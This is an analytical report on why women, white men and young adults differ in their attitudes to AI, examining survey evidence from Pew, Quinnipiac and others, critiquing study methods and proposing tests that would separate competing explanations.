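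This account fits women's lower optimism particularly well. When Borwein and colleagues asked people to describe AI's benefits in their own words, women were 6 to 7 points more likely than men to say they did not know what the benefits were, and 2 to 3 points more likely to be unsure or to see none. Men more often named efficiency, productivity, and medical and scientific advances. People who cannot think of a benefit will easily conclude that the risks are greater.

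Women have caught up with men in trying chatbots but not in optimism about AI, which is evidence against explaining the gap by familiarity. Having tried a chatbot once may be a poor measure of familiarity, however. In 2026, 27% of men and 20% of women used chatbots daily, and 35% of men and 25% of women said that chatbots helped their productivity. Men may therefore be more optimistic because they get more out of the tools. This differs from the familiarity explanation, because if chatbots suit the tasks that men do more often, women may be judging their own experience correctly, and further training will not necessarily change their minds.

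The gender gap persists among AI experts, all of whom know the technology well. McClain and colleagues found that 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States. This 27-point gap is much wider than the 10-point gap among the public, but in both groups men were about 1.8 times as likely as women to be positive. Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* adds that male experts, like men in general, were more positive than women about AI's effect on education, the environment and medical care. Male and female experts may work in different branches of the field. If women more often study AI's harms, for example, that could widen the gap among experts even if men and women know equally much about AI.

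Small studies of students and professionals give mixed results. *Educational gaps and factors associated with artificial intelligence adoption among Egyptian periodontists* (2026), a survey of 275 gum specialists, found no significant gender difference in knowledge of AI or concern about it, as the familiarity account would predict. *Artificial intelligence anxiety, digital well-being, and future career concerns* (2026) found that anxiety about AI did differ by gender among engineering and information technology students in Jordan, despite their technical training. Gender accounted for about 5% of the variation.

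People who use AI more may come to like it, but people who like it may also choose to use it more. Beliefs about AI can also change without any change in use. In an experiment with Danish workers, described in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) gave a random group expert estimates of the time that ChatGPT could save them. The workers' beliefs changed, and the change lasted at least two weeks, but they did not use ChatGPT any more than before. They blamed employers' restrictions and a lack of training.

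### Concern for other people

Women may also worry more because they give more weight to harm that AI does to other people. *Women Worry, Men Adopt* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) cites earlier research in which women showed more social compassion and a stronger commitment to equality, and uses British data to argue that such concerns keep women from using generative AI. On this view, women's hesitation is a moral judgement about the technology, and is reasonable if the harms are real.

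Stephany and Duszynski used a British government survey that asked about AI in 2023 and 2024. They built an index from four yes-or-no items on whether a respondent saw AI as a risk to mental health, the climate, data privacy or jobs. They then tested how well the index predicted weekly personal use of generative AI, alongside education, occupation and digital literacy. They used random forests, which combine many decision trees and rank each trait by how much it contributes to the prediction. Among adults aged 18 to 35, the index ranked second for women and fifth for men.

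These rankings are weaker evidence than they look. The index contributed 9–18% of the model's predictive power, which the abstract of the paper's first version incorrectly described as the share of variation in use that the index explained. The model also did not predict well. Its accuracy was between 0.61 and 0.70, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The paper's appendix allows a more direct check. The table uses its figures for 4,927 respondents in 2024. The shares of women and men naming each risk are calculated from the number and gender of the people who named it.

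| Risk named | Women naming it | Men naming it | Weekly use among these women | Weekly use among these men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40% | 36% | 11.9% | 18.7% |
| Data privacy | 23% | 26% | 11.8% | 21.0% |
| Mental health | 11% | 9% | 13.9% | 33.4% |
| Climate | 8% | 9% | 18.7% | 27.8% |
| All respondents | – | – | 14.7% | 20.4% |

Women were slightly more likely than men to name jobs and mental health, and slightly less likely to name privacy and the climate. Across the four risks, the average share naming each one was about 20% for both women and men. British women were hardly more worried than British men on the study's index, so the index cannot show that women use AI less because they worry more.

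The remaining possibility is that the same worry affects women's behaviour more than men's. In the first version of the paper, Stephany and Duszynski attributed the wide gender gaps in AI use among worried people to lower use by worried women. This fits the results on privacy, where worry went with lower use among women but not among men. It does not fit the results on mental health, where the gap was widest. Women who named that risk used AI about as often as women in general, while men who named it used AI far more than men in general. Age could be one reason, if young men both use AI heavily and hear more about its effects on mental health.

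The study is best known for linking optimism about AI's effect on society to a large rise in young women's use of AI. The survey questioned different people each year, so the researchers paired respondents from 2023 with respondents from 2024 who matched them in age, gender, education and occupation. They then compared pairs in which the 2024 respondent was more optimistic with the other pairs. In the first version, with about 8,000 respondents, they called this a "synthetic-twin" panel and concluded that greater optimism raised young women's use from 13% to 33%. In the revised version, with about 9,200, they call it score matching, report a rise from 14% to 34%, and warn that the method does not identify causes.

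The warning is necessary because two strangers of the same age and occupation can differ in many other ways, and regular use may cause optimism rather than result from it. The contrast with men is also small. In the same comparison, young men's use rose 16 points, from 22% to 38%, while women's rose 20 points. The researchers describe women's rise as statistically significant and men's as not, but that does not show that the 4-point difference between the two rises is significant.

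The four items also don't separate concern for others from concern for oneself. A woman who names jobs may be thinking of her own, and one who names mental health may be thinking of her own or her children's. Pew's 2026 survey comes closer because it had separate questions about society and the respondent's own life. The gender gap on harm was 7 points for society and 6 for the respondent's own life, and the gap on benefit was 11 and 12 points respectively. If concern for others were the main cause, the gap should have been clearly wider for society.

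### Anxiety about the technology

Psychologists have looked for an emotional cause. In *Gender differences in artificial intelligence*, Russo, Romano and colleagues (2025) surveyed 335 volunteers, nearly all Italian and with an average age of 30. They measured "AI anxiety", meaning fear and apprehension towards AI, using 21 items such as whether learning how an AI product works makes the respondent anxious. Women averaged 4.00 on the seven-point scale and men 3.52. The gap in self-rated knowledge of AI was larger, at 2.99 for women and 4.17 for men.

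Among both men and women, more anxious people had less positive attitudes to AI, but the link was about twice as strong in men, so the gender difference shrank as anxiety rose. The researchers' model implies that at a low anxiety score of 2, women's attitudes were about 0.45 points less positive than men's on a five-point scale, while at a score of 5 the difference almost vanished. Anxiety therefore cannot be the whole explanation, because calm women were still less positive than calm men. Russo and colleagues suggest that many women feel distant from technology, whether or not it frightens them, because it has long been associated with men.

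Explaining the gap by anxiety also risks being circular. A person who is anxious about AI is, nearly by definition, concerned about it, so the finding that women are more anxious may only restate the gap. The anxiety scale helps explain the gap only where it measures a separate feeling, such as discomfort with learning to use the tools, and that feeling overlaps with familiarity and confidence.

Other studies have mixed results on whether women are more anxious. *Exploring perceived AI substitution in future accounting frameworks* (2026) reports higher anxiety among women (3.47 against 3.22 on a five-point scale) in a sample where men and women had similar levels of adaptability and trust in AI. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence–Based Precision Mental Health Technologies Among Psychology Trainees* (2026) also found women more anxious. But *Psychometric validation of the Turkish Brief General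 AI Self-Efficacy Scale* (2026), a study of trainee teachers, found no significant gender difference, and knowledge of AI was the only demographic predictor of anxiety.

In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* (2025), Uğur and Dursun of Sakarya University in Türkiye found that men were more concerned than women about some aspects of AI. They surveyed 1,151 adults and measured nine attitudes on five-point scales. Men scored higher on anxiety about losing jobs to AI (2.95 against 2.83) and on discomfort with interacting with it (2.91 against 2.70). Women scored higher on "technoparanoia", the fear of surveillance, control and misuse (3.49 against 3.27), and on willingness to learn about AI (4.10 against 3.94). In a simple comparison, men and women did not differ significantly in general anxiety about AI, but women scored slightly higher after controls for age, employment and other traits.

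The difference in job anxiety was no longer significant after Uğur and Dursun corrected for making nine comparisons, which at the usual 5% level carry up to a 37% chance of finding at least one difference where none exists. The differences in technoparanoia, interaction anxiety and willingness to learn remained significant. The study therefore does not establish that men fear for jobs more than women do, but it also gives no support to the idea that women are more anxious about AI because they fear for jobs. Women's greater willingness to learn is hard to reconcile with a general aversion to the technology. AI users in the sample were also more anxious than non-users (3.82 against 3.60), the opposite of what the familiarity account predicts. The respondents were volunteers recruited through mailing lists, social media and public institutions, so these averages cannot be generalized to a whole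 population.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A modified version of Borwein and colleagues' experiment could separate risk aversion from the weight that people give to losses. Participants could read about one company whose AI is certain to create 100 jobs, and another whose AI is equally likely to create 200 or none. Both plans create 100 jobs on average, and neither can destroy jobs. If women support the first plan as much as men do but the second less, risk aversion contributes to the difference, because neither plan involves a loss. If men and women support both plans equally and differ only over plans that could destroy jobs, women probably give more weight to losses. Measuring risk aversion with a longer series of gambles, instead of a single choice, would show whether women who are exactly as cautious as men still see more danger in AI.

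Another version could describe possible job losses and vary whose jobs are at stake. The risk exposure account predicts that women's extra caution will be greatest when AI threatens clerical work and will shrink or reverse when it threatens the jobs of lorry drivers, most of whom are men. If women care more about other people, they should be more cautious than men in both cases, even when the losses fall on strangers in a distant town.

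Humlum and Vestergaard's experiment supplied only information, so testing whether familiarity explains the gender gap would require giving people experience with AI. Researchers could offer a random half of a sample several months of access and training, and measure everyone's attitudes before and after. If women's optimism rises to match men's among those who received the training, familiarity helps explain the gap. If both groups become more optimistic by the same amount, training changes opinions of AI but doesn't explain the gap. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would also show whether attitudes change before or after people use AI, which the British survey could not do.

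Such experiments need many participants because they measure how much a gap changes. With 3,000 people split evenly by gender and between two versions of a question, and answers near 50%, the margin of error for the change is about 7 points, even before allowing for weighting. That is as large as the gender gap in Pew's question about harm to society. Halving the margin would take 12,000 people, about four times as many as Borwein and colleagues surveyed.

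## The white male effect and whether AI shows it

Most explanations of the gender gap compare all women with all men, which can hide large differences among men. One such difference is the white male effect, the tendency of white men to rate hazards as less risky than everyone else does. If opinion on AI follows the same pattern, it is as important to explain why white men aren't worried as why women are.

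### The survey behind the idea

*Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) reports telephone interviews with 1,512 English-speaking Americans. Respondents rated the health risk to the American public from each of 25 hazards, including nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and suntanning, on a scale from 1 ("almost no health risk") to 4 ("high health risk").

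White men gave significantly lower ratings than white women on all 25 hazards, and lower ratings than nonwhite men on 20. Nonwhite men and women differed significantly only on stress. If biology made women more fearful, nonwhite women should also have given higher ratings than nonwhite men, so the researchers looked to power and social position for an explanation.

The finding about nonwhite respondents is less certain than the one about white respondents. The sample had 616 white men and 659 white women, but only 97 nonwhite men and 117 nonwhite women. If answers varied equally in both groups, a gender gap among nonwhite respondents would have to be about 2.5 times as large as one among white respondents to be statistically significant. The nonwhite group also combined 113 Black, 58 Hispanic, 28 American Indian and 15 Asian respondents, whose views may have differed.

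Many white men saw as much danger as everyone else. Flynn and colleagues averaged each person's 25 ratings and found that white men, 41% of the sample, made up more than two-thirds of the lowest-scoring quarter. They then removed white men from the data, starting with the lowest scorer, until the remaining white men had the same average as all other respondents. This meant removing 246 men, or 40% of the white men. Later papers usually give the figure as 30%.

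This procedure cannot show that the 246 men were a distinct type, because removing enough low scorers from any group with a low average will eventually bring the rest up to everyone else's level. The share of each other group that scored as low as these men is a better guide. It was 15% for white women, 16% for nonwhite men and 6% for nonwhite women. Very low ratings were therefore much more common among white men, but not unique to them.

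The 246 men were better educated, richer and more conservative than the other respondents. Of these men, 43% had a degree, compared with 26% of the others, and 48% were conservative, compared with 33%. They also had more faith in authority. 48% trusted government and industry to manage the risks of technology, compared with 31% of the others, and half opposed letting local residents close a badly run nuclear plant, compared with a quarter of the others. But controlling for education, income, politics and other traits barely weakened the link between being a white man and giving low risk ratings.

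White men's views again differed from those of other groups in a second national survey, reported by Finucane, Slovic and colleagues (2000) in *Gender, Race, and Perceived Risk*, although Asian men's views resembled white men's on some risks. *Gender, race, and perceived environmental risk*, a study of a heavily polluted stretch of the Mississippi known as "Cancer Alley", also found white men unusually willing to accept risk, so the effect is not limited to people who live far from the hazard.

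### Vulnerability, trust and identity

Flynn and colleagues suggested that women and nonwhite men see more danger because they are more vulnerable and have less control over what happens to them. Their survey gave this some support: 45% of white respondents and about 66% of nonwhite respondents reported serious environmental health problems where they lived. Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004) extended the idea by considering people's experience of discrimination and their economic and physical vulnerability. *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007) reports that feelings of vulnerability play a part, but that gender and race still predict risk perception after controlling for them. For AI, the vulnerability account predicts the most worry among people with the least protection against its harms, such as those a faulty hiring or policing system could hurt. It also predicts that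 white men worry less on average, but that those whose jobs are at risk worry more than those whose jobs are safe.

The same researchers also proposed that white men see little risk in technology because they "create, manage, control, and benefit from so much of it". This explanation rests on trust and benefit, which leads to a different prediction about AI. People who gain from AI and trust those in charge of it should be relaxed about it, whatever their race, while a white man who gains nothing from it and distrusts technology companies should be as worried as anyone else.

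The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues rejected both accounts as incomplete. *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, a 2005 draft by Kahan, Braman and colleagues, argued that people accept or dismiss claims of danger in whichever way protects their group's standing. The revised version, published in 2007, calls this identity-protective cognition. The theory sorts worldviews on two scales. One runs from hierarchical to egalitarian, according to whether a person thinks rank and traditional roles should decide who gets what. The other runs from individualist to "solidarist", according to whether a person thinks people should fend for themselves or depend on one another.

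On this account, the white male effect comes from men who are both hierarchical and individualist. They gain respect through business, industry and authority, so a claim that industry poisons people also threatens their standing. Kahan and colleagues tested the theory in a survey of 1,800 people about environmental dangers, guns and abortion. They found that gender and race mattered only in combination with worldviews.

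How worried hierarchical, individualist white men seem depends on which dangers a survey asks about. The Cultural Cognition Project (2012), Kahan's research programme, found that they saw high taxes on business as a danger to society.

Identity-protective cognition could predict either low or high concern about AI. If these men see AI as a triumph of private enterprise, the theory predicts that they will dismiss warnings about it. If they see it as a machine that will replace managers and engineers, the theory predicts that they will take the warnings seriously. Because the theory fits both results, it doesn't explain either of them, so a fair test has to establish how these men see AI before measuring how much they worry about it.

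### Gender, race and worldview in AI surveys

Direct tests of the effect for AI are scarce, because surveys usually report gender and race separately. Separate figures cannot establish the effect, because different breakdowns by gender and race combined can produce the same totals. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 36% of men and 43% of women expected AI to harm society. *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports 43% for white adults and lower figures for other groups, which together imply about 34% for everyone else. The table gives two hypothetical breakdowns that fit these totals, assuming that 62% of adults are white and that each racial group is half male.

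| Hypothetical breakdown | White men | White women | Other men | Other women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gender gap in both groups | 40% | 47% | 31% | 38% |
| Gender gap only among white adults | 37% | 49% | 34% | 34% |

Like the 1994 data, the second breakdown has a gender gap among white people but not among others. But white men are not the least worried group in either breakdown, and they can't be in any breakdown that fits the totals. If fewer than 34% of white men expected harm, more than 39% of other men would have to expect it to keep the average for men at 36%. The figure for other women would then have to be below 29% and also below the figure for white men. Sampling error could hide a small white male effect here, but a large one is very unlikely.

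The published totals don't show whether white men are especially common among the people who worry least. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) comes closer to showing this. It applies latent class analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers, to nine questions about AI from a Pew survey of August 2024. Of 5,255 respondents, 29% fell into a group that was extremely concerned about nearly everything, and 11% into the least concerned group. The other two groups lay between them.

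Men had about twice women's odds of being in the least concerned group rather than the largest group, but white adults were not overrepresented in it. Hispanic adults had 1.6 times the odds of white adults, and people in the "other race" category had 2.6 times the odds. Black and Asian adults also had higher estimated odds than white adults, but chance could explain these differences. The least concerned group did not share the 1994 men's other traits either. People with higher incomes had slightly lower odds of belonging to it, while education, party and ideology made no clear difference.

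These results are evidence that the white male effect does not simply carry over to AI, but they are not conclusive. Rafe and colleagues entered gender and race as separate terms, so they assumed that being male had the same effect on the odds in every racial group. White men could still differ from white women more than Hispanic men differ from Hispanic women. The group's answers also varied widely, so it may combine people who are confident about AI with people who have hardly thought about it.

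*From tools to thieves* (2025), which asked people for metaphors describing AI, found that women trusted AI less than men did, but that nonwhite participants, particularly Black participants, trusted it more than white participants did. A University of Michigan survey of 742 people, led by Oliver Haimson, likewise found women less positive about AI than men, and people of colour more positive than white people. Neither result fits the idea that groups with less power are always more wary of new technology. Haimson's team suggests that Black participants may be hopeful about AI's potential while knowing that it can harm them.

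The vulnerability account fits the findings better when the questions concern actual or specific harms. Rafe and colleagues found that Black adults' odds of being in the extremely concerned group were 1.4 times those of white adults. Members of that group worried about bias, misuse of personal information, job losses and other harms. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (2026) gives one of the few figures for gender and race together. In its January poll, 33% of nonwhite women said AI had harmed them personally, compared with 20% of all voters. The article highlights this group because its figure was the highest, and picking out the highest figure can exaggerate differences. It gives no comparable figure for white men.

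Research on worldviews gives mixed support to identity-protective cognition. For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021, using questions adapted from Kahan's work. They measured individualism, egalitarianism, risk aversion and scepticism about technology. Their model explained 27% of the variation in how much people thought AI would benefit them, compared with 13% for the model without these measures. Part of that improvement was almost guaranteed, because one of the scepticism questions was about worry over where technology is leading.

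People with more individualist views were more supportive of AI, as Kahan's theory would predict if they see it as a product of free enterprise. But people with more egalitarian views also tended to be more supportive, the reverse of the usual finding for other technologies. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest the public may expect automated decisions to be less biased than human ones. The researchers examined each worldview separately, so they did not test whether hierarchical, individualist white men differed from everyone else. The survey predates ChatGPT, and its respondents came from an opt-in panel.

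Conservatives in the survey were less supportive of AI in general but more supportive of its use in predictive policing and autonomous weapons. This may be because people judge AI partly by the institution that uses it, which would fit both Kahan's theory and the trust account. Technical risks alone would not easily explain the pattern, since a weapon seems more dangerous than a shopping recommendation.

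### What a proper test needs

Testing for the effect requires a model in which the gender gap can differ by race:

concern = a + b₁ × man + b₂ × white + b₃ × (man × white)

"Man" and "white" each equal 1 for people in that group and 0 for everyone else. The interaction term, b₃, measures how much the gender gap among white people differs from the gap among others. A negative b₃ is necessary for the white male effect but not sufficient. In the second row of the table above, b₃ is strongly negative, yet white men worry more than nonwhite men and women. Researchers therefore also have to compare white men with each of the other groups.

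The result can depend on whether researchers compare differences or ratios. In the 1994 survey, 40% of white men and 15% of white women had very low scores, a gap of 25 points. Among nonwhite respondents, 16% of men and 6% of women did, a gap of about 10 points. But in both groups, men were between 2.6 and 2.8 times as likely as women to score that low. Only 16 nonwhite men and 7 nonwhite women had such scores, but the example still shows why researchers should choose their measure before they see the results.

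Estimating b₃ also takes a large sample, because b₃ is the difference between two gaps. For answers near 50%, the 1994 sample would give b₃ a margin of error of about 15 points even without weighting. With a survey the size of Pew's in February 2026, the margin would be about 7 points, assuming the design effect of 1.35 that Rafe and colleagues report for the 2024 survey. Pew's existing data could therefore reveal a large white male effect if someone ran the analysis. Comparing the gender gap among white adults with the gap among Black adults alone would have a larger margin, about 11 points.

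The most distinctive part of the original finding was that white men were concentrated among the lowest scorers, which averages alone would not show. A group of moderately worried people can have the same average as a group divided between the alarmed and the indifferent. A proper test would therefore report the full distribution of scores for white men, white women, and men and women of other races. Rafe and colleagues found that men were overrepresented among the least concerned but did not differ clearly from women in how often they were extremely concerned. So the gender gap may come mostly from a minority of very relaxed men, as in 1994, although these men were not especially likely to be white.

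To test identity-protective cognition, researchers would also have to analyze worldview together with gender and race, and ask the same people about older hazards. If hierarchical, individualist white men dismissed the risks of nuclear power but not those of AI, the difference would be due to the technology rather than the sample. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked about nuclear power and coal plants as well as AI, so their data could be used for a first test.

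### Why pollution may be a poor guide to AI

The 1994 survey asked mostly about dangers to health, several of which fell more heavily on people with little money or influence. Flynn and colleagues pointed to hazardous waste sites in nonwhite neighbourhoods, pesticide exposure among farm workers and lead poisoning among children of colour. A well-paid white man could often avoid these dangers by living and working elsewhere. He has less protection from software that can do legal research, accounting or programming, because the education that got him his position trained him for the work at risk.

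Professional workers seem to recognise that AI threatens jobs. A Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026 found that 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. But only 30% of all workers were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete. Identity-protective cognition could contribute to that difference, if people resist the idea that a machine could replace the skills that earn them respect. But many workers may know their own jobs well and see that AI cannot yet do them. Quinnipiac's published tables do not show whether white men were especially likely to expect job losses without worrying about their own jobs.

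The people who build AI may differ in race from those who ran the nuclear and chemical industries. Flynn and colleagues observed that the advocates of accepting technological risks were mostly white men. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues surveyed 425 master's students who had taken a graduate AI course at Georgia Tech, most of whom worked in technical fields. They were 81% male, but 48% were Asian and 41% white. If people worry less about a technology they help to create and profit from, the gender gap for AI should be much like the gap for older technologies, but the racial pattern should differ, with Asian Americans among the least worried. Pew's finding that Asian adults are the most optimistic racial group fits this prediction.

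## How young adults became as worried about AI as older people

The gender gap in attitudes to AI has hardly changed in recent years, but the age gap in concern has almost closed in Pew Research Center's surveys. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the share of each age group who felt more concerned than excited about AI.

| Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | Oldest minus youngest |
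|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% | 12 |
| December 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% | 16 |
| August 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% | 19 |
| August 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% | 20 |
| June 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% | 9 |
| June 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% | 4 |

Between December 2022 and August 2023, the first months after the release of ChatGPT, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group. From then until June 2026, it rose another 13 points among adults under 30 and 3 points among those aged 30 to 49, barely changed among the oldest, and fell 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. These changes cancelled out, so the national figure was 52% in both August 2023 and June 2026.

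Among people in their fifties and early sixties, almost all of the fall in concern was matched by a rise in the middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", since the "more excited" share was 7% in 2023 and 8% in 2026. Among under-30s, the "more excited" share fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026.

Pew Research Center doesn't publish the number of respondents in each age group. If about 400 of the 3,488 people in its June 2026 survey were under 30 and about 1,000 were 65 or over, the remaining 4-point gap between the two groups has a margin of error of about 6 points, so they may well be equally worried. The 24-point rise among young adults is too large to be due to chance. Pew added some telephone interviews after June 2024, but most people still answered online, so the change in method can't explain the rise either.

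### Which way the age divide runs

The oldest adults are still slightly more concerned about AI than the youngest, but the youngest were the most negative when Pew asked for a forecast in February 2026. The table's figures are from Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026). The columns headed "with a view" leave out people who were not sure.

| Age | Society: negative | Not sure | Negative, with a view | Own life: negative | Not sure | Negative, with a view |
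|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 48% | 8% | 52% | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| 30–49 | 39% | 12% | 44% | 30% | 17% | 36% |
| 50–64 | 38% | 12% | 43% | 28% | 19% | 35% |
| 65 and over | 35% | 21% | 44% | 28% | 29% | 39% |

Among people with a view, adults under 30 are the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, while the three older groups differ little from one another. On AI's effect on their own lives, the youngest and oldest adults are only 3 points apart, and the middle-aged are the least pessimistic.

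As in Annenberg's survey, older adults are uneasy but less likely to predict harm. Only 4% of those aged 65 and over are more excited than concerned, but 29% could not say how AI would affect them. Young adults have therefore become as concerned as older people, and they are also the most pessimistic about society.

### Work for people starting out

The most common explanation for the change is the job market. Employers can shrink their junior staff without dismissing anyone by hiring fewer beginners, so the people affected are those who do not yet have a career. This may do them lasting harm, as a poor start in the labour market did in a large body of research cited in CSLS's *The Weakest Link*, a report on young Canadians' job prospects.

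Young Americans' expectations have moved in the direction this account predicts. The share of adults under 30 who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 61% in August 2024 to 73% in June 2026. It rose from 66% to 74% among those aged 30 to 49, from 69% to 72% among those aged 50 to 64, and from 58% to 63% among those 65 and over. The youngest group changed most, but only drew level with other people of working age. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation, with 81% expecting fewer job opportunities.

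Young workers are not especially afraid of losing the jobs they have. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 26% of employed Gen Z respondents were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, compared with 34% of millennials, 25% of Gen X and 35% of baby boomers. The groups are small, so these differences could be due to chance. But the result still fits the account, because someone working in a shop at 21 may expect to keep that job but doubt that an office will hire them at 23.

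Young people have more working years ahead of them, and so more to lose if jobs disappear, but this age effect cannot explain why they became more worried. People under 30 had just as many working years ahead of them in 2024, when they were less likely than those aged 50 to 64 to expect job losses. Something must have happened since then to change how they see those years.

### What happened to young people's jobs

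The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people. The paper divides occupations into five groups by how easily language models could take over their tasks. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest.

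Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall. Firms mostly made the reduction by hiring fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where AI does tasks for people rather than helping them work. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed occupations. The records show no sign of mass job losses, but the drop in hiring of young people is the kind of harm a worried 23-year-old might expect.

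It is less clear whether AI caused the shortfall. Iscenko and Millet (2026) rejected the idea that an earlier version of these figures was an early sign of AI's effect, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves call their results descriptive. The shortfall shrinks when they control for the education that occupations require, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in ADP's records. But the shortfall remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which makes expensive credit a less convincing cause. SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain.

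The French evidence is similar. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, as people with jobs kept them, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, describes a downturn in programming jobs in France and the United States that seems to have mainly affected young entrants, even though the industry's output was growing. Still, DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that it is too early to determine AI's total effect on employment.

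Canada is the main counterexample. In Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI, although it grew more slowly for younger workers. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that Canadian businesses had been hiring less regardless of exposure. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that a later Statistics Canada study reached a similar conclusion. CSLS points to another cause, a rapid rise in temporary residents competing for the kinds of jobs young people usually take. However, the Bank of Canada reports that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations find it increasingly hard to get work.

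Young Canadians can evidently face a poor job market for reasons that have little to do with AI. But an applicant who never hears back from an employer cannot tell whether the cause was software, interest rates or 200 other applicants. If young people blame AI for a weak market, that market can make them worry about AI even if they are wrong about the cause. The Canadian figures are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that AI caused the hiring slump than against the idea that the slump contributed to the worry. They also do not refute a forecast about the next 20 years.

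### Whether worry rose most among the most exposed

Between August 2024 and June 2026, concern rose by 16 points among adults under 30 and by 4 among those aged 30 to 49. It fell by 9 points among those aged 50 to 64 and did not change among the oldest adults. This pattern fits fairly well with American payroll data, which show damage to jobs concentrated among people starting their careers.

The timing fits less well. Young workers' employment began to lag behind that of older workers in early 2023, but concern among under-30s fell from 42% to 39% between 2023 and 2024. It then rose to 47% in June 2025 and 55% in June 2026. The employment shortfall in exposed occupations widened from 15% to 19% over about the last year of that period, but the two increases may be unrelated. Young people may have reacted only once the shortfall was publicized, but the first version of the Stanford study appeared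 in August 2025, after half of the increase in concern since 2024.

A rough calculation suggests that lost openings alone did not produce the rise. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at the ADP firms was 2% below its 2022 level. If their jobs in exposed occupations had grown by 10%, as their other jobs did, their total employment would have been 10% above that level, so about 12 jobs were missing for every 100 in 2022. People aged 22 to 25 make up about a third of Pew's youngest group. If the same shortfall held nationally, at most about 4 jobs were missing for every 100 adults under 30, while concern rose by 16 points. Many people can apply for the same job, so the shortfall may have affected more than 4%, but much of the rise probably came from people who feared a bad market or knew someone in it, such as students who had not yet applied for jobs.

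Expecting job losses also does not reliably make people more concerned about AI. Between 2024 and 2026, people aged 50 to 64 became slightly more likely to expect fewer jobs, but they were the only group whose concern clearly fell. Those aged 30 to 49 became 8 points more pessimistic about jobs but only 4 points more concerned. In Pew's February survey, the gap in pessimism between young adults and people past retirement age was narrower for their own lives (9 points) than for society (13 points), although that difference could be due to chance. The opposite should be true if young adults were pessimistic mainly because they feared for their own careers.

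A more direct test would compare young people with each other, but Pew and Quinnipiac have not published such a comparison. If exposure matters, worry should have risen more among those hoping to work in software or customer service than among trainee nurses and electricians. Among workers of all ages in Quinnipiac's poll, 32% of white-collar and 22% of blue-collar workers were concerned about their own jobs, as exposure would predict. However, the two groups were equally likely to expect fewer jobs overall.

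### Learning, creativity, the environment and general gloom

Many young adults have other reasons to dislike AI. One is that it may make people worse at thinking and making things for themselves. In Annenberg's survey, under-30s were 22 points more likely than over-65s to expect harm to education and skills. This concern looks less specific to the young in Quinnipiac's survey, where 68% of Gen Z expected AI to do more harm than good in education, compared with 66% of millennials, 67% of Gen X and 60% of baby boomers. Among people who gave an opinion, all four figures are between 67% and 72%.

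Age groups differ more clearly on creativity. In Pew's February survey, 20% of adults under 30 felt that using chatbots hurt their creativity and 25% felt that it helped. Among chatbot users alone, the share who saw harm was about 30% for those under 30, 23% for those aged 30 to 49, 17% for those aged 50 to 64 and 9% for those 65 and over. Answers about productivity and relationships varied much less with age, so young users were not just giving gloomier answers in general. They may see more harm to creativity because of what they use chatbots for, if more of them are still learning to write or draw. Pew has no earlier figures to show whether the feeling has grown.

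The widest age gap in Annenberg's survey, 32 points, was on the environment. Concern for the environment would explain why young adults stand out more in their forecasts for society than for their own lives, since pollution and water shortages are shared harms. It is less convincing as the whole cause of the rise since 2024, because young people could have cared as much about the climate in 2021, when they were the least worried about AI. It could explain the rise only if they have since come to connect AI with environmental damage, perhaps through disputes over data centres. A repeated survey question about AI and the environment would show whether that happened.

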